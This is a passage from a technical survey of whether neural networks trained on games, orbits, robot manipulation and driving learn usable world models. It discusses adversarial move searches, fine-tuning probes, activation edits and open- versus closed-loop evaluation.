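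The results from random openings support this explanation. The strongest attack succeeded in 66.7% of games after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. The last rate is 48 percentage points higher than the rate from familiar openings.

The network trained on human games also had fewer chances to make a mistake. Against random moves, it played for about 50 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the other network, presumably because it soon checkmated such a weak opponent. But game length explains only part of the difference, since its failure rate per reply was also lower, at about 0.4% compared with 1.3%.

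Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network has not captured the abstract rules of chess. The failures show that its ability to play legal moves depends on how familiar the position is, but it could be failing either to track the board or to apply the rules to it. Trying to move a piece that isn't there, or one that belongs to the opponent, clearly points to an error in tracking the board. The most common errors, such as moving a blocked piece or leaving the king in check, could come from either failure, and the strongest attack caused more of these errors than the other attacks did. This fits the earlier finding that the network's illegal moves were often illegal on the decoded board too.

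### Long games and sampled moves

No training game had more than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately. Many of the networks became extremely unreliable as soon as a game passed that length, especially those trained on large datasets to spread their probability over the legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board representation that is independent of the game's length.

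At least some of these failures have a simpler explanation. The networks follow the design of GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence. Training provides no useful vectors for places beyond the end of the longest training game. This could disrupt even a network that had tracked the board perfectly until then.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 networks with the LLaMA design, which encodes position without learning a vector for each place. Some of these kept making legal moves after move 150, but many still did worse after that point. The LLaMA networks were still unsound. The strongest attack broke the one trained on human games in 65.9% of games from familiar openings, and most of the LLaMA networks' errors came before move 150.

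The length limit also casts doubt on a comparison between training targets. Against its own preferred moves, the network trained to spread its probability over legal moves in human games failed in 90% of games. But Balogh and Jelasity attribute only 34% to illegal moves and 2% to false endings. The network's games lasted 120 moves on average after the opening, so many of the remaining failures probably came after the training length. Spreading the probability does seem to help when networks are compared by how many moves they last. Among the networks trained on ten million random games, the one with this target lasted 81 moves against the strongest attack, compared with 51 for the next-move network.

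Sampling moves did not protect the networks. When the human-game network sampled each part of a move from the four most probable options, according to their probabilities, the strongest attack on it succeeded in 65.4% of games, up from about 38% without sampling. Against the random-game network, its success rate fell slightly, to 95.8%, while that of adversarial detours rose from 51.6% to 94.4%.

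The illegal-move oracle assumes that the network will play its top-ranked reply. It also succeeds when the network samples its replies, and Balogh and Jelasity infer from this that it finds whole regions where the network's knowledge is poor, rather than isolated errors. But sampling also adds errors, because when a piece has only one legal destination, three of the four options for that part of the move are illegal.

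### What one failure proves

A single legal history followed by an illegal reply disproves soundness. Unlike the compression and distinction tests, this test doesn't depend on a probability threshold. None of the 24 original networks is sound. But one failure does not rule out a model of the board, just as the Manhattan network's illegal turns did not rule out a map.

The success rate of an attack measures how easily a particular search finds an error, not how often the network will fail in use. Someone who deploys a policy where nobody is trying to break it should care more about its failure rate on realistic histories. The attack becomes more important if users are hostile or if a rare failure would be very harmful.

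An unsuccessful search proves much less than a successful one. If a network played 1,000 games without a failure, its failure rate would probably be below 0.3%, because $0.997^{1000}\approx 0.05$. This bound applies only to games drawn from the same openings against the same opponent. The human-game network failed in about 6% of games against the board-state oracle and about 38% against the illegal-move oracle. When Balogh and Jelasity changed the illegal-move oracle to consider the total probability of all illegal replies, the figure rose to 48%. A tester who had stopped after the first attack would have greatly underestimated how often the network can be made to fail, and there may be stronger attacks than the third.

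For a robot or a car, the same kind of search needs a simulator that can try out possible events and determine which actions break a constraint. A failure in the simulator is a failure of the real system only if the simulated history could happen in the real world.

### Labels that depend only on the state

A policy that never breaks a rule may still have learned nothing that helps with other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and a partly different group of colleagues test for this with an *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others when the data allow many. Despite its name, the method does not train a classifier on a network's activations. It fine-tunes the network, which means training it further on a new task:

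1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 histories, each labelled according to the state it reaches.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other histories.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the original network each time, and compare the predictions for pairs of histories.

A state that was not among the 100 examples has no correct label. But if the network generalises from the state, it should give the same label to any two histories that reach the same state. Suppose in four repetitions a network predicts 0, 1, 1, 0 for both history $a$ and history $b$, and 0, 0, 1, 1 for history $c$. Its predictions for $a$ and $b$ always match, while its predictions for $c$ match them only half the time, as expected by chance. This is the right pattern if $a$ and $b$ reach the same state and $c$ reaches a different one.

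One score measures whether the network gives matching predictions for histories that lead to the same state. The other measures whether it gives unrelated predictions for histories that lead to different states. Each has a maximum of 1. As with compression and distinction, both scores are needed, because a network that always predicted 0 would get a perfect first score.

### What the probe found in Othello

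The paper tested five kinds of network trained on Othello, whose top-ranked moves were legal 99.2% to 99.9% of the time. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the state and 0.62 for distinguishing states. Without any training on Othello games, the same transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves in 20 million games did not help it generalise from the board and made it worse at telling boards apart.

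Yet the same paper shows that this training helped with more natural tasks. Earlier training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% at predicting which colour had more discs, from 85.5% to 96.5% at predicting whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, and from 96.7% to 99.6% at predicting whether Black had more discs along the edge. So the network had learned something about the board that it could use for a new purpose.

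Random labels may hide this knowledge. A network that represents each square separately will tend to treat boards that differ by one disc alike. This is sensible when it is counting discs, but lowers its score for distinguishing states when every board has an unrelated label. The test boards were also unusually similar, because all of them came from 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders. (This stops a network from doing well just by noticing which histories contain the same moves.)

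The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples instead of 100, the transformer scored 0.86 for respecting the state and 0.36 for distinguishing states. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. The original network was the same each time, so neither score measures only what the network had learned before fine-tuning.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks group states by their legal actions by calculating the score for distinguishing states separately for pairs with the same legal actions and pairs with different ones. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 on different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on boards with different legal moves. The other four kinds of network showed the same pattern.

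The pattern is easier to see in a simpler world, where an agent stands at one of five positions on a line and can go left, go right or stay. A move is illegal only at the ends, so the three middle positions have the same legal actions. Mamba, a network that keeps a compressed memory of the history instead of rereading all of it, chose a legal action every time. It scored 0.93 for distinguishing positions with different legal actions, but only 0.76 for distinguishing positions with the same legal actions.

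The paper also fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board. The networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

The evidence is weaker that the networks lose the other differences between boards. Boards with the same legal moves probably also share more discs, so a fair comparison would use pairs that differ on the same number of squares. A network can also represent two states similarly and still tell them apart, as Beckmann and colleagues found for intersections with the same legal turns. A hundred fine-tuning examples may be too few for a network to learn to use such small differences.

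### Predicting orbits without the force

The best-known result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* comes from a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The transformer predicted the planets' next positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well, because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses with a law that applies to many other problems. It gives the force between a sun of mass $m_1$ and a planet of mass $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

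$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

To find out whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the force. For the real solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. In five samples, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance.

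A much simpler method did well when it received the true state and predicted the force from the two most similar examples. The program recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples. The examples therefore contained enough information for a learner that knew the state.

One objection is that a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the network could not have worked out the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two correct force values for each test system, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it failed too.

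The five strange formulas are weaker evidence than the poor predictions. A search program will return some formula even if the predictions are mostly noise, so the formulas do not show that the network applies five different laws.

### Kepler's model and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure to the design of the network and its input. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random vector, so neighbouring positions had unrelated vectors at the start of training. After training, a linear readout of these vectors explained only about 86% of the variance in position. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map of space can't calculate distances, let alone forces.

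This can't be the whole explanation, because the network predicted positions almost perfectly and so must have had precise information about them. But that information may have been in a form that fine-tuning couldn't turn into a distance.

Their second explanation is the long record of past positions. For a short time step $\Delta t$ and a sun of mass $M$, Newton's law gives

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-(\Delta t)^2\,GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{\lVert\vec r_t\rVert^3}.$$

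The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one if the sun's mass is known. A network that receives hundreds of positions can also make predictions by fitting an ellipse to them and following it. Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make predictions stable. They found that networks with a long record learned to fit ellipses, while networks that could use only the immediate past developed representations of the force.

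So a network that fails the test for Newton's law may still model orbits well, in a form that makes the force hard to calculate. The fix doesn't transfer directly to the original data, because Liu and colleagues kept the sun's mass constant. In the earlier experiment the mass varied, so two positions would not have been enough to predict the next.

### Transitions that follow from other transitions

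*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) tested whether networks can work out the effects of actions they have never seen. In one of its worlds, "left" leads from each of 1,024 states to another, chosen at random, and "right" always undoes "left". If "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from state 1 to state 2. Detkov and Thomson withheld 5% of the transitions, all of which could be deduced from the remaining ones in this way.

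They trained networks on the same two-action paths in two ways. In next-state training, the network receives the state after the first action before it predicts the result of the second. In compositional training, it receives only the starting state and the actions, so it has to work out the intermediate state.

With next-state training, the networks learned 100% of the transitions in their training data but predicted only 0.1% to 0.4% of the withheld ones. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training made no difference. In a world with 8,192 states, the same network with compositional training predicted 97.0% of the withheld transitions.

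A network trained to predict the next state can memorise the result of each action in each state, so it doesn't have to connect different transitions. Hiding the intermediate state apparently makes memorising less useful. Even then, the networks took about 13 times as long to reach 50% on the withheld transitions as they took to learn the ones in their training data.

Compositional training has limits too. In a world where the order of two actions doesn't matter, Detkov and Thomson withheld some transitions that could be inferred only from other withheld transitions. Networks trained on two-action paths predicted 95% of the withheld transitions that needed one step of inference, 49% of those that needed two and 15% of those that needed three. Longer training paths helped, but no network learned that repeating an action three, four or five times returned to the starting state, even if its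 training paths were long enough to show this.

These networks predict states rather than choose actions, so the result bears on whether a network models the effects of actions. It probably applies less to Othello-GPT or the Manhattan networks, which receive no description of the intermediate states, so their training is closer to compositional training. A robot policy that receives a new camera image after every movement is more like a network with next-state training. Detkov and Thomson found a similar difference when an agent moved through a virtual 3D environment. Networks that did not receive the intermediate images predicted 83% to 93% of the withheld views, while networks that received them predicted about half, barely more than a method that only shifted the pixels.

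### A missing model or a failed transfer

A network that fails at a new task may lack the necessary model of the state. Or it may have the model in a form that the new task can't easily use, or fine-tuning may have found another way to fit the few examples. For example, the Othello tasks refer to black and white discs, while Othello-GPT stores discs as "mine" or "yours", so fine-tuning a similar network on these tasks would also have to teach it to account for whose turn it is.

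Three comparisons can help explain why fine-tuning fails. Fine-tuning an untrained copy of the network shows whether the earlier training helped. Training a learner on the true state shows whether there were enough examples. Training a small readout on the original network, with the network's weights frozen, shows whether the information was already there. If the readout succeeds and fine-tuning fails, the transfer failed to use information the network already had.

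The orbital experiment passes the second comparison, so the examples did not cause the failure. But the results of Liu and colleagues leave open whether the network lacked a model or had one more like Kepler's. The failure in the experiment with left and right is much better evidence that something is missing from the network, because the withheld transitions belonged to the original task and required no fine-tuning.

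How a network is trained can also affect whether it uses a state it represents. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) compared networks that solve cube puzzles. Networks trained explicitly on the state of the cube represented it more accurately than networks given standard fine-tuning. Editing the represented state also changed their moves more often, which suggests they relied on it more.

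The clearest case of failed transfer comes from general language models. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, the coordinates of an orbiting planet and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor. All three could almost certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

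## Judging robot manipulation policies

A board game has one rule book, so everyone agrees on which moves are legal. For a robot arm, a "legal" action can mean four things, which require very different amounts of information about the world.

| A legal action... | Facts it depends on | What can enforce it besides the policy |
|---|---|---|
| keeps every joint within its limits | The arm's own angles and speeds, which its sensors measure | The low-level controller |
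| avoids collisions | The positions and shapes of the arm and everything near it | A collision checker with an accurate map of the scene |
| has its preconditions in place | Relations such as whether the gripper holds the cup or the drawer is open | A planner that checks them, if the robot has one |
| helps to complete the task | The goal and the effects of later actions | Usually nothing |

The low-level controller, the software that turns a requested hand movement into motor commands, normally cuts off any command that would take a joint past its limits. Even a policy that output random numbers would therefore stay within them. A perfect score for joint limits is evidence about the policy only if the tester scores its requests before the controller corrects them. Many controllers also stop the arm when the force on it gets too high, but only after it has hit something.

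A policy that sees the whole scene also needs less memory than Othello-GPT, which never sees the board. If a camera has a clear view of the table, the policy can locate the cup from the current image. It needs memory when something blocks the view, such as a box in front of the cup or the gripper covering the block it is about to grasp. Contact depends on facts that an image may not show, such as how heavy or slippery an object is. The robot can discover these only by touching the object, and it has to remember them if they affect what it should do next.

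### What probes find in OpenVLA

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It has seven billion parameters and learned from nearly a million demonstrations on real robots. It receives only the current image, so any state model it has must describe the present scene rather than record past events.

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on all 33 of the model's hidden layers, counting the input embeddings as the first. They took ten simulated tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of manipulation tests. In each task, the robot picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. At each layer, one probe predicted facts about objects, such as whether the bowl was on the plate, and another predicted facts about the action, such as whether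 the gripper held the bowl or should move towards the plate. Accuracy was above 90% in most layers for both kinds of fact, but much lower in the first layer.

These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Lu and colleagues discarded only labels that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, so always answering "false" could be 98% accurate for some of the rest. The weak result in the first layer suggests that constant answers don't fully explain the figures, but Lu and colleagues didn't compare them with results from an untrained network or control labels.

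The scenes also varied very little, with only the two bowls changing places between tasks. All the data came from five successful runs of each task. A probe could therefore do well by recognising which task was under way and how far the arm had got. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of variety made probing much easier. Failed runs would be a better test because they would show whether the probe still outputs "grasped" when the gripper has closed on nothing.

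### Predicting how the picture will change

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for the fourth claim, a model of how actions change the state. They represented the image at step $t$ by the average of its patch embeddings, $e_t$, and trained probes on OpenVLA's later activations to predict the change

$$\Delta e=e_{t+K}-e_t.$$

Across the four LIBERO suites (groups of tasks), the best probes explained 9% to 18% of the variance one step ahead and 52% to 67% thirty steps ahead. They always did better than probes trained on the raw embeddings alone. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model.

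Similarity between successive images can't explain this directly, because the probe has to predict the difference between them. If it predicted no change, it would explain almost none of the variance. But predicting a difference can be easy for another reason. Suppose a number in the embedding varies around a fixed average, and the correlation between its value now and its value $K$ steps later is $\rho$. A linear prediction of the change from the present value alone then achieves

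$$R^2=\frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

A value that is unusually high now will probably be lower later. This tendency explains only 1% of the variance when $\rho=0.98$ but 40% when $\rho=0.2$, without any information about robots. It could account for part of the rise with $K$.

It can't account for all of the result, because it explains at most 50% of the variance when the correlation is positive, and the probes trained on raw embeddings should benefit from it too. OpenVLA's activations therefore seem to add something, though this may only be clearer information about the current task and its stage. In a set of similar demonstrations, knowing these is enough to predict roughly what the picture will look like thirty steps later.

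A model of dynamics would also have to predict what happens if the arm does something else. The natural test is to give the policy two different actions for the same image and check whether the predicted changes differ as physics requires. Cao and colleagues did something similar for Othello by comparing two legal moves from the same position. Molinari and colleagues only compared predictions along recorded runs, and averaging over the image patches prevented them from making interventions. They also found weaker evidence of a world model in versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on these tasks. The transition probe therefore shows that the activations help predict the usual course of a task, but not that OpenVLA models the effects of its actions.

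### Instructions that are encoded but not followed

Even a good probe doesn't show whether the policy uses what the probe finds. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for the instruction given to the robot. It tests two vision-language-action models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future video as well as actions.

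In the LIBERO-Object suite, each scene contains several groceries, and the original instruction always names the same one. Jiang and colleagues kept the scene fixed and changed only this name, for example from ketchup to milk. The new target was visible, within reach and present in the training data. They recorded which object the robot committed to reaching for, and whether it completed the task with that object. They repeated the test on real robots in six scenes. All figures are percentages of trials.

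| Policy | Went to original target | Completed task with it | Went to new target | Completed task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| π0.5, real robot | 80.8 | 74.2 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.5 | 90.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 94.2 | 90.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| FastWAM | 98.3 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 96.3 | 84.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

With the original instructions, all four policies succeeded at least 98% of the time in the simulated suite. If a policy is told to fetch the milk and mistakenly fetches the ketchup, its action is legal in the first three senses but not in the fourth, which depends on the goal.

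Language does affect the policies. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, success fell to between 49% and 87% on LIBERO-Object, and to between 4% and 12% on LIBERO-Goal, where the same scene allows several tasks. Changing the noun also reduced π0.5's success on the original task from 98.2% to 69.5%, but didn't make it fetch the new object.

Linear probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly from the activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The other two policies were not tested this way. The probes used activations at the words of the instruction, which include the object's name, so their accuracy is less surprising than it sounds. For the same reason, the representation they found may not count as *learned* by the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. The probes show that the networks retain the word "milk", but not that they have connected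 it with the carton in the image.

Other measurements may help explain the failure, though Jiang and colleagues say the measurements don't establish its cause. In π0.5, instruction words accounted for roughly a quarter of the attention measured during action generation on LIBERO, and about a tenth on the real robot. After fine-tuning, the activations at these words varied more with the scene and less with the named object.

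This experiment tests whether a policy uses its instruction, not whether it models the physical state. A robot that reaches accurately for the ketchup may represent the ketchup's location, or may be repeating a movement that always worked in that scene. The study does show that a fact can be easy to decode from a policy but have little influence on the choice it should determine. The same could be true of an object's position, and testing that requires moving the object.

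### Moving the objects

LIBERO's standard tests repeat the training tasks with only tiny changes in the objects' starting positions, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*. Their extended version moves objects much further. OpenVLA and the older model π0 never succeeded when an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units.

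The way the policies failed is more informative than how often they failed. The hand tended to go where the object had been during training. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing, the hand still closed on the empty spot. When they put a can of soup there, it grasped the can. A policy that relied on locating the bottle but had trouble reaching unfamiliar places would fail in other ways.

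Overall scores can hide this failure. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports that OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall on LIBERO-PRO but solves none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks. Its score comes from tests that change an object's appearance or the wording of the instruction, where a memorised movement still works. *GLaD* (2025) reports a similar pattern for two other policies. On LIBERO-Object, both succeeded 97% of the time with reworded instructions but only 3% and 4% of the time with changed positions.

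Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found a less complete collapse. The table shows some of their success rates in percent.

| Policy | Unchanged | Changed layout | Changed starting pose of the arm | Changed camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 31.6 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 | 37.2 | 59.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 70.4 | 6.6 | 15.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 | 50.3 | 4.3 |

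The layout scores are this high partly because they combine two changes, adding distracting objects and moving the target. Distractors did little harm to several policies, while moving the target did much more. LIBERO-PRO's position test is also harsh because it swaps objects' positions, so a memorised movement leads to the wrong object.

The low scores for a changed starting pose also suggest memorised movements. The objects haven't moved, so a policy that used the positions of its hand and the target could correct for the new start. But moving a camera doesn't change the physical state, so failure in that test shows only that the policy can't recover the state from an unfamiliar view.

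Newer policies do better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus for π0.5. But the policy that paper introduces still drops by 21.3 percentage points, to 67.3%, when the layout changes.

Singh and Kanjilal's policy, RageVLA, is the clearest exception to the pattern of memorised movements. It still succeeded in 86.5% of episodes when they moved the target by 28 cm. They trained it on more than 130,000 simulated runs, most with objects in random positions, whereas LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations of each task in almost the same layout. As with the random walks in Manhattan, varied training data make it harder to succeed by memorising routes.

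In RageVLA, a separate network first lists the objects and their positions, and the part that chooses actions receives this list along with the images. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions but left the images unchanged, the success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy depends on the listed positions. This shows that a robot policy can use a represented state. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces one, because the first network learned to report positions from labels supplied by the simulator.

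Neither LIBERO-PRO nor LIBERO-Plus changes an object's mass or friction, and neither is designed to test whether a policy remembers an object that has gone out of sight. Their results are mainly about perception, and give little evidence of whether a policy tracks the hidden facts for which a robot most needs memory.

### Editing a robot policy's activations

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them while it attempted another task in a different scene. By their measure, π0.5 followed the movements of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The effect was much weaker in two other policies, SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%).

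They also tried this on a real arm, after moving the original object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position. It picked up the wrong block if one was there, and otherwise its gripper closed on nothing. Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations encode movements to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why policies fail when objects move.

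The first conclusion is better supported than the second. In the simulated experiment, the researchers replaced the activations for every action at what appear to be the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action generator. By then, a policy may already have used the object's position to work out its movement. Inserting those activations would reproduce the old movement even in a policy that had located the object perfectly. Edits near the output of Othello-GPT were uninformative for a similar reason. A better test would change only the network's representation of the object's position, at an earlier layer, and let the later layers work out the movement.

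Most other edits to robot policies have different aims. Grant and colleagues list several that change the arm's speed, the height of a lift or the choice of object. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) pushes activations towards those of successful runs, and *RoboIRS* (2026) steers π0.5 and another policy with the weights of a linear classifier to make successful runs more likely. Such edits may improve a robot, but a direction that separates success from failure can combine many things, so it needn't represent any particular fact about the scene.

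### A test plan for one task

Suppose the instruction is "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The policy controls an arm with one camera above the table and another on its wrist, and almost always succeeds in the usual layout. The following tests would show whether it uses the carton's position:

1. **Score the four kinds of legality separately.** Record each movement the policy requests before the controller corrects it. Count requests beyond the joint limits, collisions, attempts to release the carton without holding it, and completed tasks.
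2. **Move the carton.** Try many positions within reach, and keep everything else the same. Record where the gripper first closes as well as whether the task succeeds. Along one direction, let $x_0$ be the carton's usual position, $x$ its new position and $g$ the place where the gripper closes. Then fit
$$g=x_0+\beta(x-x_0).$$
If $\beta$ is near 1, the hand follows the carton, and if it is near 0, the hand goes to the old place. Fit small and large displacements separately, because a policy may adjust to the first and not the second.
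3. **Swap or remove the carton.** Put the juice where the milk usually stands, and the milk where the juice was. Then take the milk away. Grasping the juice in the first case and air in the second would indicate a memorised movement. Also leave the scene alone and change "milk" to "juice" in the instruction, so that failure to follow words isn't mistaken for failure to locate objects.
4. **Hide the carton.** Let the policy see it in one of two places, then lower a screen that covers both. The images are now the same, so only a policy that remembers can reach for the correct side. Score the first movement, before the wrist camera can see behind the screen. A policy like OpenVLA, which receives only the current image, can't pass this test.
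5. **Change the weight.** Use identical cartons, one full and one empty. After a first lift, put the carton back in the same place and let the policy try again. If the full carton slipped the first time, a policy that remembers its weight should lift it more slowly or grip it more firmly the second time.
6. **Edit the represented position.** Train a probe for the carton's position on runs with varied layouts, using the controls described for board games. At a middle layer, shift the decoded position 10 cm to the left and leave the real carton where it is. Repeat the edit at every step, because each new image shows the true position. If the policy uses the decoded position, the hand should start towards a point 10 cm to the left, while a random edit of the same size should not have this effect.

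With 200 runs for each condition, the margin of error on a success rate is at most about seven percentage points. The second test should come first because it needs no access to the network. If $\beta$ is near 0, an accurate probe for the carton's position would only be another example of information that is encoded but doesn't control the action. If $\beta$ is near 1, the policy must be getting the position from somewhere, and the sixth test can help show where.

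## Judging driving policies

A driving action is legal if it obeys traffic rules, keeps the car within the drivable area and causes no collision. An end-to-end driving policy has to meet all these conditions with a single output. It takes camera images or other sensor data, usually with the car's speed and a route command such as "turn left", and produces steering and braking commands or a path for the next few seconds.

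Some of the facts that decide legality aren't in the current image. At an American four-way stop, the driver who arrived first goes first. Once all the cars have stopped, the scene looks the same whatever order they arrived in, so a policy needs memory to determine whose turn it is. Avoiding a collision also depends on what other drivers are about to do. *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior* (2017) treats drivers' aggression and intentions as hidden states and trains a network to infer them.

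Other road users may be out of sight. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a girl near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to preliminary findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), she had got out of a queuing car and run into the road between it and the car ahead. In a statement quoted in Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026), Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Although a policy can't locate a child who is out of sight, it can represent the chance that somebody will step out between cars queuing outside a school, and drive more slowly.

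In Othello, a program can list the legal moves before the player chooses. Whether a car's path was free of collisions becomes clear only afterwards, and may depend on luck. A car that never moved would also break few rules, so driving benchmarks usually score progress as well. Nor is standing still always harmless. In December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars when a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, as Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

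### Recorded drives and live ones

In open-loop testing, the policy receives recorded sensor data, and the tester compares its planned path with the human driver's or checks it against the recorded traffic. The plan doesn't affect the sensor data the policy receives next. In closed-loop testing, the policy controls a real or simulated car, so its actions do affect that data.

Suppose a car is $y_t$ metres from the centre of its lane. At every step, the policy adds a small steering error $e$ and corrects a share $k$ of the existing offset:

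$$y_{t+1}=(1-k)\,y_t+e.$$

A careful human driver stays near the centre, so $y_t$ is about 0 in every recorded frame and an open-loop test measures only $e$. Two policies with an $e$ of 5 cm therefore get the same open-loop score, even if $k$ is 0.2 for one and 0 for the other. In a closed-loop test, the car with the first policy settles $e/k=25$ cm from the centre, while the car with the second is two metres from it after 40 steps.

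Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well open-loop scores predict driving. They trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator, then compared each network's error in predicting an expert's steering with its success at reaching destinations in an unfamiliar town. With recordings from one forward-facing camera, the absolute correlation was only 0.39. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 when they included two side-facing cameras. Both changes add views from which the car has to correct its course, so the score begins to reflect $k$ as well as $e$.

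These correlations cover only the half of the networks with the better open-loop scores. Leaving out the rest usually lowers a correlation, but developers have to choose among fairly good networks. In one comparison, two networks predicted the steering about equally well, but one completed most trials and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The expert supplied the throttle and brake in all these tests, so the results don't cover stopping for red lights or pedestrians.

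### Copying the driver

Causal confusion occurs when a policy bases its action on something that merely accompanies the expert's action in the training data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

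Past actions can mislead a policy in the same way, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. Suppose a recording with ten frames a second shows a car waiting at a red light for 30 seconds and then moving off. A policy that repeats the previous action is right in all 300 frames of waiting and wrong only in the one where the driver starts to move. In a closed-loop test, it would wait forever, but its legal-action accuracy at that light would be perfect because it would never run the red light.

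De Haan and colleagues tested for causal confusion by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs in several control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted the expert's moves better on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when it played. They also cite driving results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in a realistic video game with and without a record of the car's past positions. Adding the record reduced the prediction error from 0.989 to 0.834, but the car covered 46% less distance and needed an average of 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3.

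From the history, a policy can learn who arrived first at a junction or where a cyclist was before a van blocked the view. But the history also reveals the driver's recent actions, which are much easier to copy. One remedy is to find out which inputs cause the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that can ignore any subset of its inputs, then let it act or questioned the expert to find which inputs it should use. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid further questions to the expert by varying the system's starting state. Recorded drives alone generally can't show which input is the real cause, because the misleading input occurs together with it.

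### Driving without looking

Current speed can be as useful a shortcut as the previous action. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied planners on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. The car goes straight in 73.9% of the data. The researchers trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that receives only the route command and the car's own velocity, acceleration and yaw angle (its "ego status"). UniAD and VAD are larger planners that receive camera images as well as ego status. The table gives averages for plans one, two and three seconds ahead.

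| Policy | Distance from the human's path (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
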